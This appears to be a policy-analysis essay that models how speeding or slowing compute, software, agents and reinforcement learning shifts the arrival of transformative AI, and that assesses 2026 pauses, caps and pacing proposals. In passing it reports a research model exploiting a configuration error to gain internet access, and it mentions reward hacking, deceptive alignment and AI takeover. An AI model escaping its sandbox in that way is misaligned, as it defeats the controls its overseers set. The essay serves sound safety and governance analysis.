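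Other developers describe something similar, with less evidence. According to the newsletter post *2027*, Google's chief executive told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. The post also reports that in November OpenAI rated its model Astra 6.2 as having "High" self-improvement capability.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A company might double its pace of research by giving every researcher a good coding agent, then stay at that pace. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to produce the next improvement sooner.

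Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the effect would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, so tripling efficiency takes about three times as much effort. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A seven-point gain would therefore have to triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

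They then roughly estimated the actual effect. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, research effort rose about 9% per point. The loop would then be a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the effect has been growing, so the latest models may raise research effort by more per point than the average.

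Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast software improves. At the highest rate they list, 10x a year for the same growth in effort, only about 7% per point is needed, so 9% would be enough. If AI has only doubled productivity, the actual effect is about 4% per point, well short of either threshold. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger.

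The loop could also become strong enough for a while and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. AI may be much better at some kinds of improvement, such as rewriting the low-level code that runs on chips, than at others. If that code already achieves half of the chips' possible speed, perfecting it can at most double efficiency. Further progress would then depend on parts of the research that AI had sped up less.

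They also think AI could improve quickly at coding, mathematics and other tasks where results are easy to check, but not at most other economically useful work. Transformative AI has to change the wider world, so it could still be years away after this rapid improvement. A software lead would keep fading during those years.

#### Clawback without an explosion

Faster research reduces clawback even if the loop never sustains itself, because a software gain has less time to fade. Suppose transformative AI was three years away at the old pace, and the whole field sped up as much as METR estimated for Anthropic. Transformative AI would then arrive in about 19 months. With the half-life from the worked example, a day gained through software would bring its arrival forward by eight hours instead of three.

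An improvement that is especially useful for AI research could have negative clawback. This matters for language-model agents, for which Christiano guessed a clawback of 0.5. In the worked example, if better agents bring a gain of one day, half a day remains after a year. If those agents also made all software research 0.5% faster during that year, the extra discoveries would add 0.58 days, bringing the total gain to slightly more than a day. However, at 9% more research effort per index point, an ordinary day's progress would speed up research by less than 0.2%, so the agents would have to help research about three times as much as ordinary progress does.

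## The case for slowing heavily funded areas and speeding up lightly funded ones

Speeding up an area with positive clawback loses time now and regains some of it later. If every day has the same value, this is a bad trade for anyone who wants as long as possible to prepare for transformative AI, because less time is usually regained than lost. Christiano's view that speeding up a lightly funded area does little harm, and may even help, therefore also requires that time close to transformative AI be worth more than time now.

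### Why later time might be worth more

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano guessed that an extra day while AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day now, and often much more. His first reason was that many more researchers will work on AI risk once systems become dangerous, and they will be able to study failures in the laboratory on systems much like the ones that worry them. His second was that governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. He thought one extra day for policy in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

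In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, another post from 2023, Christiano gave examples of research that depends on better systems. They include research on reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and on deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training while hiding other aims. He expected the great majority of useful safety work to come once systems were capable enough to show these problems in interesting forms.

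Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had made a similar argument about takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, safety researchers would have a period when they knew much better what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable.

*Slowing AI crunch time*, a short post about the period just before developers deploy dangerous AI, supports the same conclusion with less confidence about the numbers. Developers could use extra time in this period to make a particular dangerous system safe, and governments would be more aware of the problem. But more people would be competing for influence, and the world might be changing much faster. The post concludes that time in this period is broadly more valuable than time before it, but that it's unclear how much more, even for particular goals.

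The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the most valuable time later still. He models safety progress before and after AGI (AI with roughly human-level general abilities) becomes possible. Once researchers have the system that matters most, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. He therefore assumes that safety progress is very fast for the first few weeks or months, fast for about another year, then back to its earlier pace, and eventually very slow. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach AGI sooner than expected and then wait briefly before deploying it.

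Besides safety research, Bostrom's results also depend on counting only the interests of people alive today and on assuming that superintelligence could greatly lengthen their lives. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in the discussion of the paper that he would not endorse counting only people alive today as his overall view.

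AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a similar idea among the arguments people make against slowing AI. If safety work goes best just before somebody builds a risky system, the best plan may be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stop. This plan and Bostrom's both need developers to stop at the right moment, whereas clawback slows progress without anyone deciding to wait.

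Christiano's estimate leaves out one large consideration, that AI systems will eventually do much of the thinking. This makes a later day more productive but also harder to get back, and he thought the two effects cancelled out.

### The break-even rule

Let a day now be worth 1 and a later day be worth *w*. Speeding AI up by one day costs one day now. If the clawback is *p*, *p* days come back later, and they are worth *w* × *p*. The net value is therefore

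value of speeding an area up by one day = *w* × *p* − 1.

With Christiano's *w* of 2, an area breaks even when *p* is 0.5, his guess for language-model agents. Speeding up all progress together has zero clawback, so it scores −1. In the worked example, compute had a clawback of −0.4 after one year, so it scores −1.8. Speeding up compute by a day loses a day now and another 0.4 days later, when time is worth twice as much.

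Slowing an area down has the opposite effect to speeding it up, so slowing AI by one day through compute is worth 1.8 present days. Slowing everything together by a day is worth 1, and slowing agents is worth nothing. Speeding software up helps only if the clawback, *p*, is greater than 1/*w*, where *w* is the value of a later day in present days. That threshold is 0.67 if a later day is worth 1.5 present days and 0.33 if it is worth three. If the value of a day for policy doubled three more times, the threshold would fall to 0.125.

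This rule overvalues software gains because it counts all the returned time at its full later value, even though much of that time comes back early. In the worked example, a software gain halves every year. If a day is gained three years before transformative AI, 0.88 days come back in total, 0.5 of them in the first year. This gain scores about +0.75 under the rule, but only +0.13 if the value of a day rises steadily from 1 to 2 over the three years.

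The result is worse if only the last few months are worth more than usual. About 34 minutes of the 0.88 days returned fall in the final three months. If earlier time had its ordinary value, a day in those three months would have to be worth more than six ordinary days for the software gain to break even.

The case for speeding anything up also gets weaker as transformative AI gets closer, because *w* is the value of later time relative to time now, and time now is becoming more valuable. Suppose the value of a day rises steadily from 1 to 2 over three years, and two of those years have passed. A day is now worth 1.59, so *w* has fallen to 1.26. Less time is also left for clawback, so a software gain returns only half a day. Its score is −0.37, even if that whole half-day is counted at the final value.

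### Room to expand

Christiano compared a neglected field to "dry tinder", because funding grows quickly once the field becomes valuable. A developer that spends $10 million on a kind of research can increase its spending tenfold by moving money from elsewhere. One that spends $10 billion may need new chips, buildings and staff first, so its spending grows more slowly and an early gain stays valuable for longer.

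The research equation makes this more exact. If research effort in a field grows steadily and has multiplied by *M* by the time transformative AI arrives, the field's own clawback is

*p* = 1 − *M*^(−λ),

where λ again measures how much extra effort speeds up research. The table uses the worked example's λ of 0.5 and a *w* of 2.

| Growth in research effort before transformative AI | Clawback | Value of speeding the field up by one day |
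|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| 2x | 0.29 | −0.41 |
| 4x | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10x | 0.68 | +0.37 |
| 100x | 0.90 | +0.80 |

Effort therefore has to quadruple for a gain to break even. It has to double if λ is 1 and grow 16-fold if λ is 0.25.

Under the formula, Christiano's range of 0 to 0.9 for agents corresponds to anything from no growth in spending to a hundredfold increase. If spending on agents had grown from millions to billions to match spending on language models, the formula would give a clawback of 0.97. His central guess of 0.5 is much lower, which allows for effects in the other direction, such as the investment that better agents attract, and for research that takes time however much developers spend.

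Growth in effort is therefore a better measure than money spent. Even a $10 billion field loses about two-thirds of an early gain if it grows to $100 billion. Low funding is useful evidence only when the field can grow and somebody will soon have a reason to pay for it. Some fields are small because they have little to offer, and others cannot expand quickly because the work has to happen in sequence, as when a company must build a factory before installing the machines.

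#### GPT-4 in 2012

The same reasoning can apply to compute if spending has a lot of room to grow. Christiano thought that having GPT-4 in 2012 would have reduced risk on net. Further progress would have been harder to make and easier to regulate. AI would already have been using a much larger share of the world's computers, leaving less spare hardware to run large numbers of AI workers. He thought an intelligence explosion would plausibly have been several times slower.

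Christiano considered the objection that the world was better prepared for AI in 2022 than in 2012, but he didn't think the extra preparation was enough to make up for the slower progress that would have followed. By 2023, however, society was investing much more in understanding and adapting to AI, so he thought speeding AI up was harmful on average.

His preference for expensive training runs follows from the same idea. He thought it would be significantly better for the training runs behind transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. If spending on a run could not exceed $100 billion, developers starting from $1 billion could increase it a hundredfold, which would take about 3.7 years at the recent growth rate of 3.5x a year, while those starting from $10 billion could increase it only tenfold, in about 1.8 years.

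The 2012 case doesn't support buying more compute today. It depends on spending having a ceiling and on early spending using up growth that would otherwise have come later. Better chips let developers do more at every level of spending, including the ceiling.

### The areas in late 2026

The next table applies the break-even rule to the worked example, with transformative AI three years away. The clawbacks come from the calculations in earlier sections. In one score, all the returned time is worth 2, and in the other, the value of a day rises steadily from 1 to 2. Where the clawback is negative, the same values apply to the extra time lost.

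| What gains the day | Clawback after 3 years | Score if later days are worth 2 | Score if the value rises steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off batch of chips | 0.90 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Software, if only compute limits research | 0.88 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Software, if people limit research too | 0.69 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Extra compute whose share halves every two years | 0.28 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Extra compute whose share halves every five years | −0.19 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
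| A better chip design, if chip research grows 10% a year | −0.50 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Compute that stays above its old path | −0.69 | −2.4 | −1.9 |

Lasting improvements in chips are the most harmful to speed up and the most useful to slow down. Buying a batch of chips early ranks lowest in the table on both counts, because the batch soon becomes a small share of total compute. Slowing such purchases would achieve little, since developers would soon make up most of the difference. The ranking depends on how long a gain lasts and what it does for other research, so heavy funding is only a rough guide to what should be slowed.

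Chip production still has some room to grow, but it has lately grown more slowly than spending on frontier training runs. This suggests that chip makers can't expand as quickly as their customers can.

A power plant or chip factory belongs somewhere in the middle of the table. If building one early also makes later ones come sooner, its score approaches that of better chips.

Agents were Christiano's main example of a neglected area, but they are now a large business, and effort on them grows mostly in line with the whole industry's budgets. If that effort grows 4x a year and transformative AI is a year away, agents are at the break-even point on the simple rule.

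Agents also help with AI research, which lowers their score. In the earlier example, agents that also sped up software research had a clawback of about −0.1, which gives a score of −1.2 when *w* is 2. Scaffolding is still a cheap part of agent research, but METR's tests suggest that this may be because little is left to gain from it.

*Reinforcement learning.* This area had extra room to expand while its share of compute was small. Suppose total compute quadruples in a year and reinforcement learning's share rises from 10% to 40%. Effort grows 16-fold, so the clawback is 0.75 and the simple score is +0.5. Once the share stops rising, effort grows only fourfold a year and the score falls to zero. If the forecast in *METR Time Horizons* is right, most of this extra room may already be gone.

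Training for tasks whose results are hard to check probably has more room left. But choosing a good research direction is one of these tasks, and an AI that did it well would remove one of the main reasons AI research still needs people. So the area might look attractive if judged only by its funding and still have negative clawback.

### Money that follows success

Success in a small area can bring money into the whole field. Habryka made this objection about RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly and which Christiano had worked on at OpenAI. Habryka thought RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. He also thought ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation.

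Christiano replied that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He thought that ChatGPT had such a large effect because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected that people credit so many separate events with huge effects on investment that together these events would explain far more variation than there was.

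The two disagreed less once they had agreed on what to count. A later reply to Habryka in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* accepts that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%. Its guess is that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks.

A much smaller response would cancel the benefit of a software gain. Suppose a software gain three years before transformative AI also puts the path of compute 0.4 days ahead. If compute grows 4x a year, that is only about 0.15% more compute, but it lowers the simple score from about +0.75 to zero. This holds only if the extra compute lasts. If investors are just spending money a year earlier than they otherwise would have, most of the effect also fades.

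### What one contributor can change

The rule gives the value of moving transformative AI by a whole day, which hardly anyone can do. Christiano made what he called a wild guess about the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten, and thought he might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Most researchers would have a far smaller effect, so the direct benefits of a safety project will often matter more than its clawback. But small effects add up if many people excuse their work on the grounds that its effect is small.

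For the same reason, Christiano did not want people to work on agents now as a way to slow AI down later. He was unsure whether better agents were good or bad overall, though he tentatively guessed they were good. He would still have hesitated to speed them up deliberately, and he strongly discouraged others from doing so as a way to improve safety. Capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements, so one more person would make little difference.

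His advice was about the side effects of publishing evaluations. He made another wild guess, that the benefits of publishing were 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from faster progress.

Christiano also favoured agents for a reason unrelated to funding. An agent that divides its work into steps people can read is easier to supervise, and it can reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model. This reasoning is closer to differential technological development, the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that improve safety. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Differential technological development can conflict with the funding argument, since a field may have high clawback and still produce dangerous systems. Christiano's safety argument has weakened since 2023,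 because developers have relied more on training agents end to end and less on the readable scaffolding he had in mind.

### How much depends on the guesses

Nobody has measured *w*, and the estimates of *p* come from simple models or judgment. If *w* is 2, Christiano's estimates for agents give scores from −1 to +0.8, a range that covers nearly every possible recommendation.

The date of transformative AI is just as uncertain. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much an action would achieve in that timeline. In the worked example, a software gain scores about −0.7 if transformative AI is three months away, 0 if one year away and +0.75 if three years away. If the three dates are equally likely, the average score is close to zero.

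The order of the areas is more reliable than their scores, because a higher clawback gives a higher score for any positive *w*. Changing *w* moves the break-even point but doesn't change which area is best to slow down. Someone who doubts that speeding up software ever helps can still agree that slowing lasting compute growth gains more time than slowing software by the same amount today.

According to *Slowing AI crunch time*, making compute more expensive would slow all developers by roughly the same amount. Limiting the spread of ideas would mostly slow those behind the leader, giving the leader more room to slow down later without losing its position. According to the post, slowing AI now also probably doesn't use up chances to slow it later, since a policy that works once may make similar policies more likely.

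### Whether later time is really more useful

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of MIRI argues against giving up early time to gain time later. He says some alignment research has to happen in sequence because each step needs concepts that the last one produced, so adding researchers near the end would not make up for lost years.

He illustrates this with a project that needs 1,000 person-years. Many people can work on 900 of them at once, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if the faster progress somehow completes the other 900 person-years.

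How much this matters depends on what kind of research alignment needs. Soares thinks theoretical work on how minds pursue goals is mostly sequential, while large teams could study the behaviour of an existing AI in parallel. Christiano expects more from experiments on real systems, which makes later time more valuable. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that practical alignment methods, without a complete theory, might be enough to keep moderately capable AI safe and use it to help with the next generation.

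Another commenter estimated that each doubling of the period between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence would add 0.5–1% to the value of the future. By this estimate, an extra day is worth about eight times as much if the period lasts three months as it is if the period lasts two years. Someone else replied that people would probably build superintelligence before they understood its basic shape, so there would be no such period to extend.

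If Soares is right that the total number of years matters most, *w* is 1 and speeding up software does harm unless its clawback is above 1. Slowing AI then always helps, but how much depends on the method. In the worked example with three years to go, a one-day slowdown through lasting compute delays transformative AI more than 13 times as long as a one-day slowdown through software.

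## Halting compute growth compared with halting software research

Most of the calculations so far concern gains or losses of a single day. Proposals to slow AI involve longer stops, and the delay a stop causes depends partly on how it ends.

### A one-year halt

The following example, which is not a forecast, uses the earlier two-input model with compute growing 4x a year, software improving 3x a year and λ set to 0.5. Effective compute normally grows 12x a year, and *A*^β, which grows in proportion to the total research done so far, doubles every year.

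Suppose compute for training and experiments stops growing for a year, then grows 4x a year again. Researchers keep working, but only with the compute they already had. *A*^β therefore rises from 1 to 1.69 instead of 2, and software improves 2.3x instead of 3x. Effective compute also rises 2.3x, which normally takes four months, so AI is eight months (0.66 years) behind when the halt ends.

The delay then keeps growing. Compute stays a year behind its old path, and software gradually falls a year behind too, because it depends on compute. The delay is 0.81 years one year after the halt ends and 0.90 years after two.

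If software research stops for a year instead, effective compute rises 4x during the halt, which leaves AI 0.44 years behind where it would have been. Researchers then return to four times as much experimental compute, which doubles the speed of research, and they still have the easy improvements left to make. In the next year software improves 5.7x instead of 3x, and most of the delay disappears.

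| Time since the halt ended | Delay from halting compute growth | Delay from halting software research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 years | 0.44 years |
| 1 year | 0.81 years | 0.18 years |
| 2 years | 0.90 years | 0.09 years |
| 5 years | 0.99 years | 0.01 years |

The two delays at the end of the halt add up to 1.11 years, although stopping both inputs together would cause a delay of exactly one year. Adding the delays counts some software progress twice, because a compute halt also slows software.

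The contrast is smaller if research also needs people and hiring continues during the halt. With the figures used earlier for OpenAI's staff, halting compute growth causes a delay of 0.60 years when the halt ends, 0.67 a year later and 0.71 after two years. Halting software research causes a delay of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.18 years at the same points.

If software improves 10x a year, halting software research causes a longer delay at first than halting compute growth. When the halt ends, the delay is 0.62 years for software and 0.53 years for compute. A year later, the compute halt has the longer delay, at 0.73 years compared with 0.26 for software.

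A real halt to software research might achieve even less, because it would free the chips that researchers use for experiments. If training takes a tenth of research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed, moving the rest into training would make training runs ten times larger, equivalent to 0.93 years of ordinary progress. AI would then be ahead of schedule during the halt. The example assumes that training compute stays on its old path, which excludes this possibility.

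### Whether developers catch up

So far, we have assumed that after a halt, compute resumes growing at its old rate from a lower level than it would otherwise have reached. Developers might instead catch up to the level of compute they would have had without the halt, which is the other possibility AI Impacts describes in *Cruxes for overhang*.

The next table adds catch-up to the worked example. Compute doubles as soon as the halt ends if half of the missed growth is recovered, and quadruples if all of it is.

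| What happens to compute when the halt ends | Delay when it ends | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It resumes its old growth rate | 0.66 years | 0.81 years | 0.90 years |
| It recovers half of the missed growth | 0.39 years | 0.44 years | 0.47 years |
| It recovers all of the missed growth | 0.11 years | 0.05 years | 0.02 years |

If compute fully catches up after a halt, the only loss is the software that researchers would have discovered with the missing compute, and that loss fades like any other software loss. A compute halt then causes less delay than a software halt of the same length.

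Which row applies depends mainly on what happens to chips during the halt. If a law limits the size of training runs but factories keep producing, developers can stockpile chips or use them to serve customers, and later move them into training. If the halt stops chip production or the building of data centres, developers have no stock to draw on. Manufacturers that cancelled an expansion would also need time to restart it.

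After a halt in compute growth, training runs can recover faster than the total supply of chips, because developers could give training a larger share of the chips they have. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that every tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed for further expansion. Even so, it projects that this reallocation could let developers keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another one or two years.

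AI Impacts considers full catch-up after a halt less realistic than it first appears, because chips alone do not guarantee it. It argues that a very large training run goes better if the developer has already done one a tenth of the size, though it does not know how much better. A halt also interrupts things that normally speed up later progress, including revenue from new models, investment, recruitment and data from users.

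The effect of a limit also depends on how it ends. Developers have no opportunity to catch up if the cap stays in force and nobody can evade it. But a cap could end overnight if the law expires, a court strikes it down or a government becomes afraid of falling behind a rival country, and developers could then use everything they had accumulated. AI Impacts suggests planning for the end from the start, for example with a ceiling that rises gradually.

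A policy that makes compute more expensive creates a smaller overhang because developers have fewer chips to bring back into use. AI Impacts considers it far too strong to say that slowing AI in general creates an overhang.

### Why a fixed cap on training compute loses force

Suppose a government forbids training runs above a fixed number of operations. Better software still raises what developers can achieve within the limit. If the cap is *C*₀ and software improves by a factor *s* each year, the effective compute of the largest permitted run after *t* years is

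*C*₀ × *s*^*t*.

To hold capability constant, the government would have to lower the cap to *C*₀/*s*^*t*. At 3x a year, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 4 × 10^23 after five. At 6x a year, it would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, apply this to chips. If training a model took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022, software progress of 3x a year would reduce the requirement to about 1,000 by 2024. They estimate that better hardware also raises computation per dollar about 1.3x a year. Together, the two trends would cut the cost of reaching a fixed capability about 3.9x a year, or 15-fold in two years. A cap on spending therefore weakens faster than a cap on operations.

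Lower caps are harder to enforce because more data centres become large enough to break them. Developers can also combine several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run on 100,000 chips spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even if this made training 30% more expensive, they think a government determined to cheat could afford it.

A cap on large training runs doesn't restrict most small-scale research. Experimental compute can keep growing, so in the worked example software still improves 3x a year. Once developers reach the cap, AI progress falls to 44% of its former pace, so progress that would have taken three years takes 6.8.

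Developers could also move chips from training to experiments, but they would gain little. If training used a tenth of research compute, moving that whole tenth would give researchers 11% more compute for experiments and speed up their work by about 5%. AI Impacts also doubts that moving staff away from scaling would add much algorithmic progress.

The cap would slow progress more if some software gains appear only in larger training runs, as the MIT study of algorithmic progress suggests. If half of the software growth in the example comes from scale, the cap removes that half as well. Progress then falls to 22% of its former pace, and the same three years' worth of progress takes almost 14 years.

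Freezing all compute, including experimental compute, has a much larger effect. Over five years, software would improve 11-fold instead of 243-fold. Three years' worth of ordinary progress would take more than 150 years in the model. But the model leaves out the possibility of a software intelligence explosion. If one occurred, freezing compute might not slow progress for long.

### What a halt does to takeoff speed

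A halt can delay transformative AI but make progress faster after the halt ends. After the one-year software halt in the example, software at first improves twice as fast as usual on a logarithmic scale, which makes overall AI progress 44% faster. Stockpiled chips could cause an even sharper jump.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* examines this possibility for takeoff speed, defined as the highest speed AI progress reaches after AI can do most intellectual work. The model's three overhangs are the fixed pools mentioned earlier, for investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. Takeoff begins when developers have used enough of the three pools combined to reach a fixed level of capability, equivalent to 10^36 units of compute.

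The capability needed for takeoff is fixed, so if investment rises faster, software and hardware contribute less before takeoff and more of their potential gains remain when it begins. This matters most for software, which has the largest potential gains and which AI researchers can improve fastest. Pausing software research has a similar effect, because investment and hardware then have to supply more of the capability needed for takeoff.

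The model also includes the effect of running many copies of a new AI system on the chips that trained it. It assumes that a hundredfold increase in investment allows ten times as many copies, which together do research about 3.2 times as fast.

The post compares a baseline with a case where developers use up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum takeoff speed rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year without the extra AI researchers, and from 24 to 52 with them. For comparison, the 30x annual growth estimated earlier is about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

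These values depend on arbitrary parameters. The post sets one rate so that takeoff begins around 2040, makes the pools run down 100 times faster once takeoff starts, and picks a scaling constant to balance the effect of investment in its central case. It calls the numbers "much more illustrative than predictive". Results from a more detailed model, published in a report on takeoff speeds, moved in the same direction when investment rose faster, but the post did not treat this as confirmation.

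A comment under the post argues that the model underestimates the benefits of spending more early. The model treats the investment pool as fixed, but the pool doubles every couple of years as chip production grows. Spending sooner gives the pool less time to grow, which leaves less room for a sudden increase during takeoff. Christiano's thought experiment about having GPT-4 in 2012 relies on the same effect.

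The model concerns takeoff speed, not the date of transformative AI. Faster investment and a software pause both speed up takeoff in the model, but faster investment brings the date closer, while a software pause delays it. Whether a later, faster takeoff is better depends on how valuable time is at each stage, which the break-even rule addresses.

### The pauses and proposals of 2026

In 2026, employees and executives of the leading AI companies began to call for slower progress. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed by 1,171 employees, asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The letter does not say whether to limit chips, training runs or research. It emphasises automated research because the signatories fear that AI could accelerate faster than people can understand or control it.

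Dean Ball, who signed it, said that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's, rather than a complete stop (quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Such a slowdown would limit future acceleration more than it would reduce present progress.

#### Pauses in training

OpenAI had already paused some training over safety and security concerns. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that the company stopped its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was very good at hacking. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

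According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It had tightened its security and barred the models from the internet during training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company also resumed internal use of its frontier models. The September pause therefore interrupted training and some of the AI help available to researchers.

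Neither pause directly slowed chip production. Once training resumed, OpenAI could use its existing chips and any that had arrived in the meantime, so the pauses resemble a halt followed by catch-up. The ban on internet access may have a more lasting effect if it makes training less efficient.

Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to better protect its models' parameters and improve alignment. Small-scale research continued. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the delay was not a response to a security incident.

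The delay affects a large training run much more than it affects compute growth or the search for better methods. At the growth rates in the worked example, a run that starts six weeks late can use 17% more compute and software that is 14% more efficient, so the model would come out later but be better than the one planned. If the following model stays on schedule, Anthropic mainly loses what it would have learned from the earlier model and the work that model would have done.

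Mynavi News also reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, and was moving more than 100 others. The reassignment slows software research more directly than the training delay does, and it could last longer. Part of the loss would still disappear after the staff returned.

#### Limits on capability and self-improvement

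In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly. This goal doesn't specify which input to restrict, such as compute or software research. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejected stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but proposed laws to slow it.

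According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. Under his proposal, a regulator could block the training or deployment of a model above a threshold if safety had not improved enough. The essay gives no values for the thresholds.

Software progress erodes a compute cap but not a capability threshold, which applies however little compute a model needs. But regulators have to predict or measure capability accurately. Chips and better methods can also accumulate while a model is blocked, so developers could advance quickly to the next threshold once regulators are satisfied that the model is safe.

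Amodei also proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a similar rule in August, with a wait of perhaps nine months after a model finishes training.

These rules limit AI labour, so they slow software research without reducing the number of chips. A rough calculation can use Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that AI assistance raises research effort by 9% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the index's recent pace, a 90-day wait leaves researchers with AI that is about 3.5 points weaker. The table also assumes that λ is 0.5 and that the wait applies to every new model.

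| Waiting period | Reduction in research effort | Reduction in the speed of software research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5% | 2% |
| 60 days | 18% | 9% |
| 90 days | 26% | 14% |
| 9 months | 60% | 36% |

Requiring researchers to wait before using new models would have a larger effect if AI were improving faster, because a model of the same age would be further behind the newest one. The rule could have little effect today but still slow a software intelligence explosion substantially. But if it ended suddenly, researchers could start using the newest models immediately.

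#### Moving compute away from research

Other proposals restrict how companies use the chips they already have. One option from Lifland and colleagues would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serving customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training more capable models and improving their software. Their simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers.

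*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) made a more detailed proposal in November. Companies would record what every chip is doing, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. From January 2027, they would use no more than 15% of their compute for work on improving capabilities, including training, experiments and the AI systems that assist with both. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should therefore use it to prepare a more durable policy.

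The example Larsen and Dean use to illustrate their disclosure system gives a delay of similar length. In it, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. Reducing this share to 15% cuts that compute by a factor of 4.3, equal to a little more than a year of growth. If the cut lasts, AI is 0.77 years behind after one year and about 1.05 years behind in the long run. This agreement only weakly supports their estimate, because the 64% is just an example and the model leaves out the AI assistance that could produce an explosion.

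Catch-up is a serious risk for this kind of policy. The company still owns all its chips and can keep buying more, so it could return them to research as soon as the cap ends. In the worked example, ending the cap after one year would leave AI only 0.19 years (about ten weeks) behind, and half of that delay would disappear within another year. Serving more customers while the cap is in place could also bring in money for more chips.

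Limiting research compute may still make better use of the time gained than a complete pause. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that pauses do not maximize the world's time at the most critical capability levels. The post recommends restrictions on research compute that governments can adjust as AI advances, combined with a tax on deploying highly capable systems.

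#### Developers that keep going

A halt at one company does not delay transformative AI if others do the same work instead. 80,000 Hours argues that companies are reluctant to slow down alone because rivals can use the time to win customers, investors and researchers. The worked example assumes the whole field halts, so it would greatly overstate the effect of a pause at a single company whose rivals are close behind.

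The same concern applies to countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American progress. It predicts that restrictions on compute or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

One reason is that giving up compute sets a developer back less than the lost percentage might suggest. If compute normally quadruples every year, a developer that gives up half of it falls only six months behind. Chinese developers would also have less advanced American models to learn from. According to ChinaTalk, this second effect would be especially important if American companies kept improving their models but delayed releasing them. A six-month delay would deprive Chinese developers of about six months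 of newer models.
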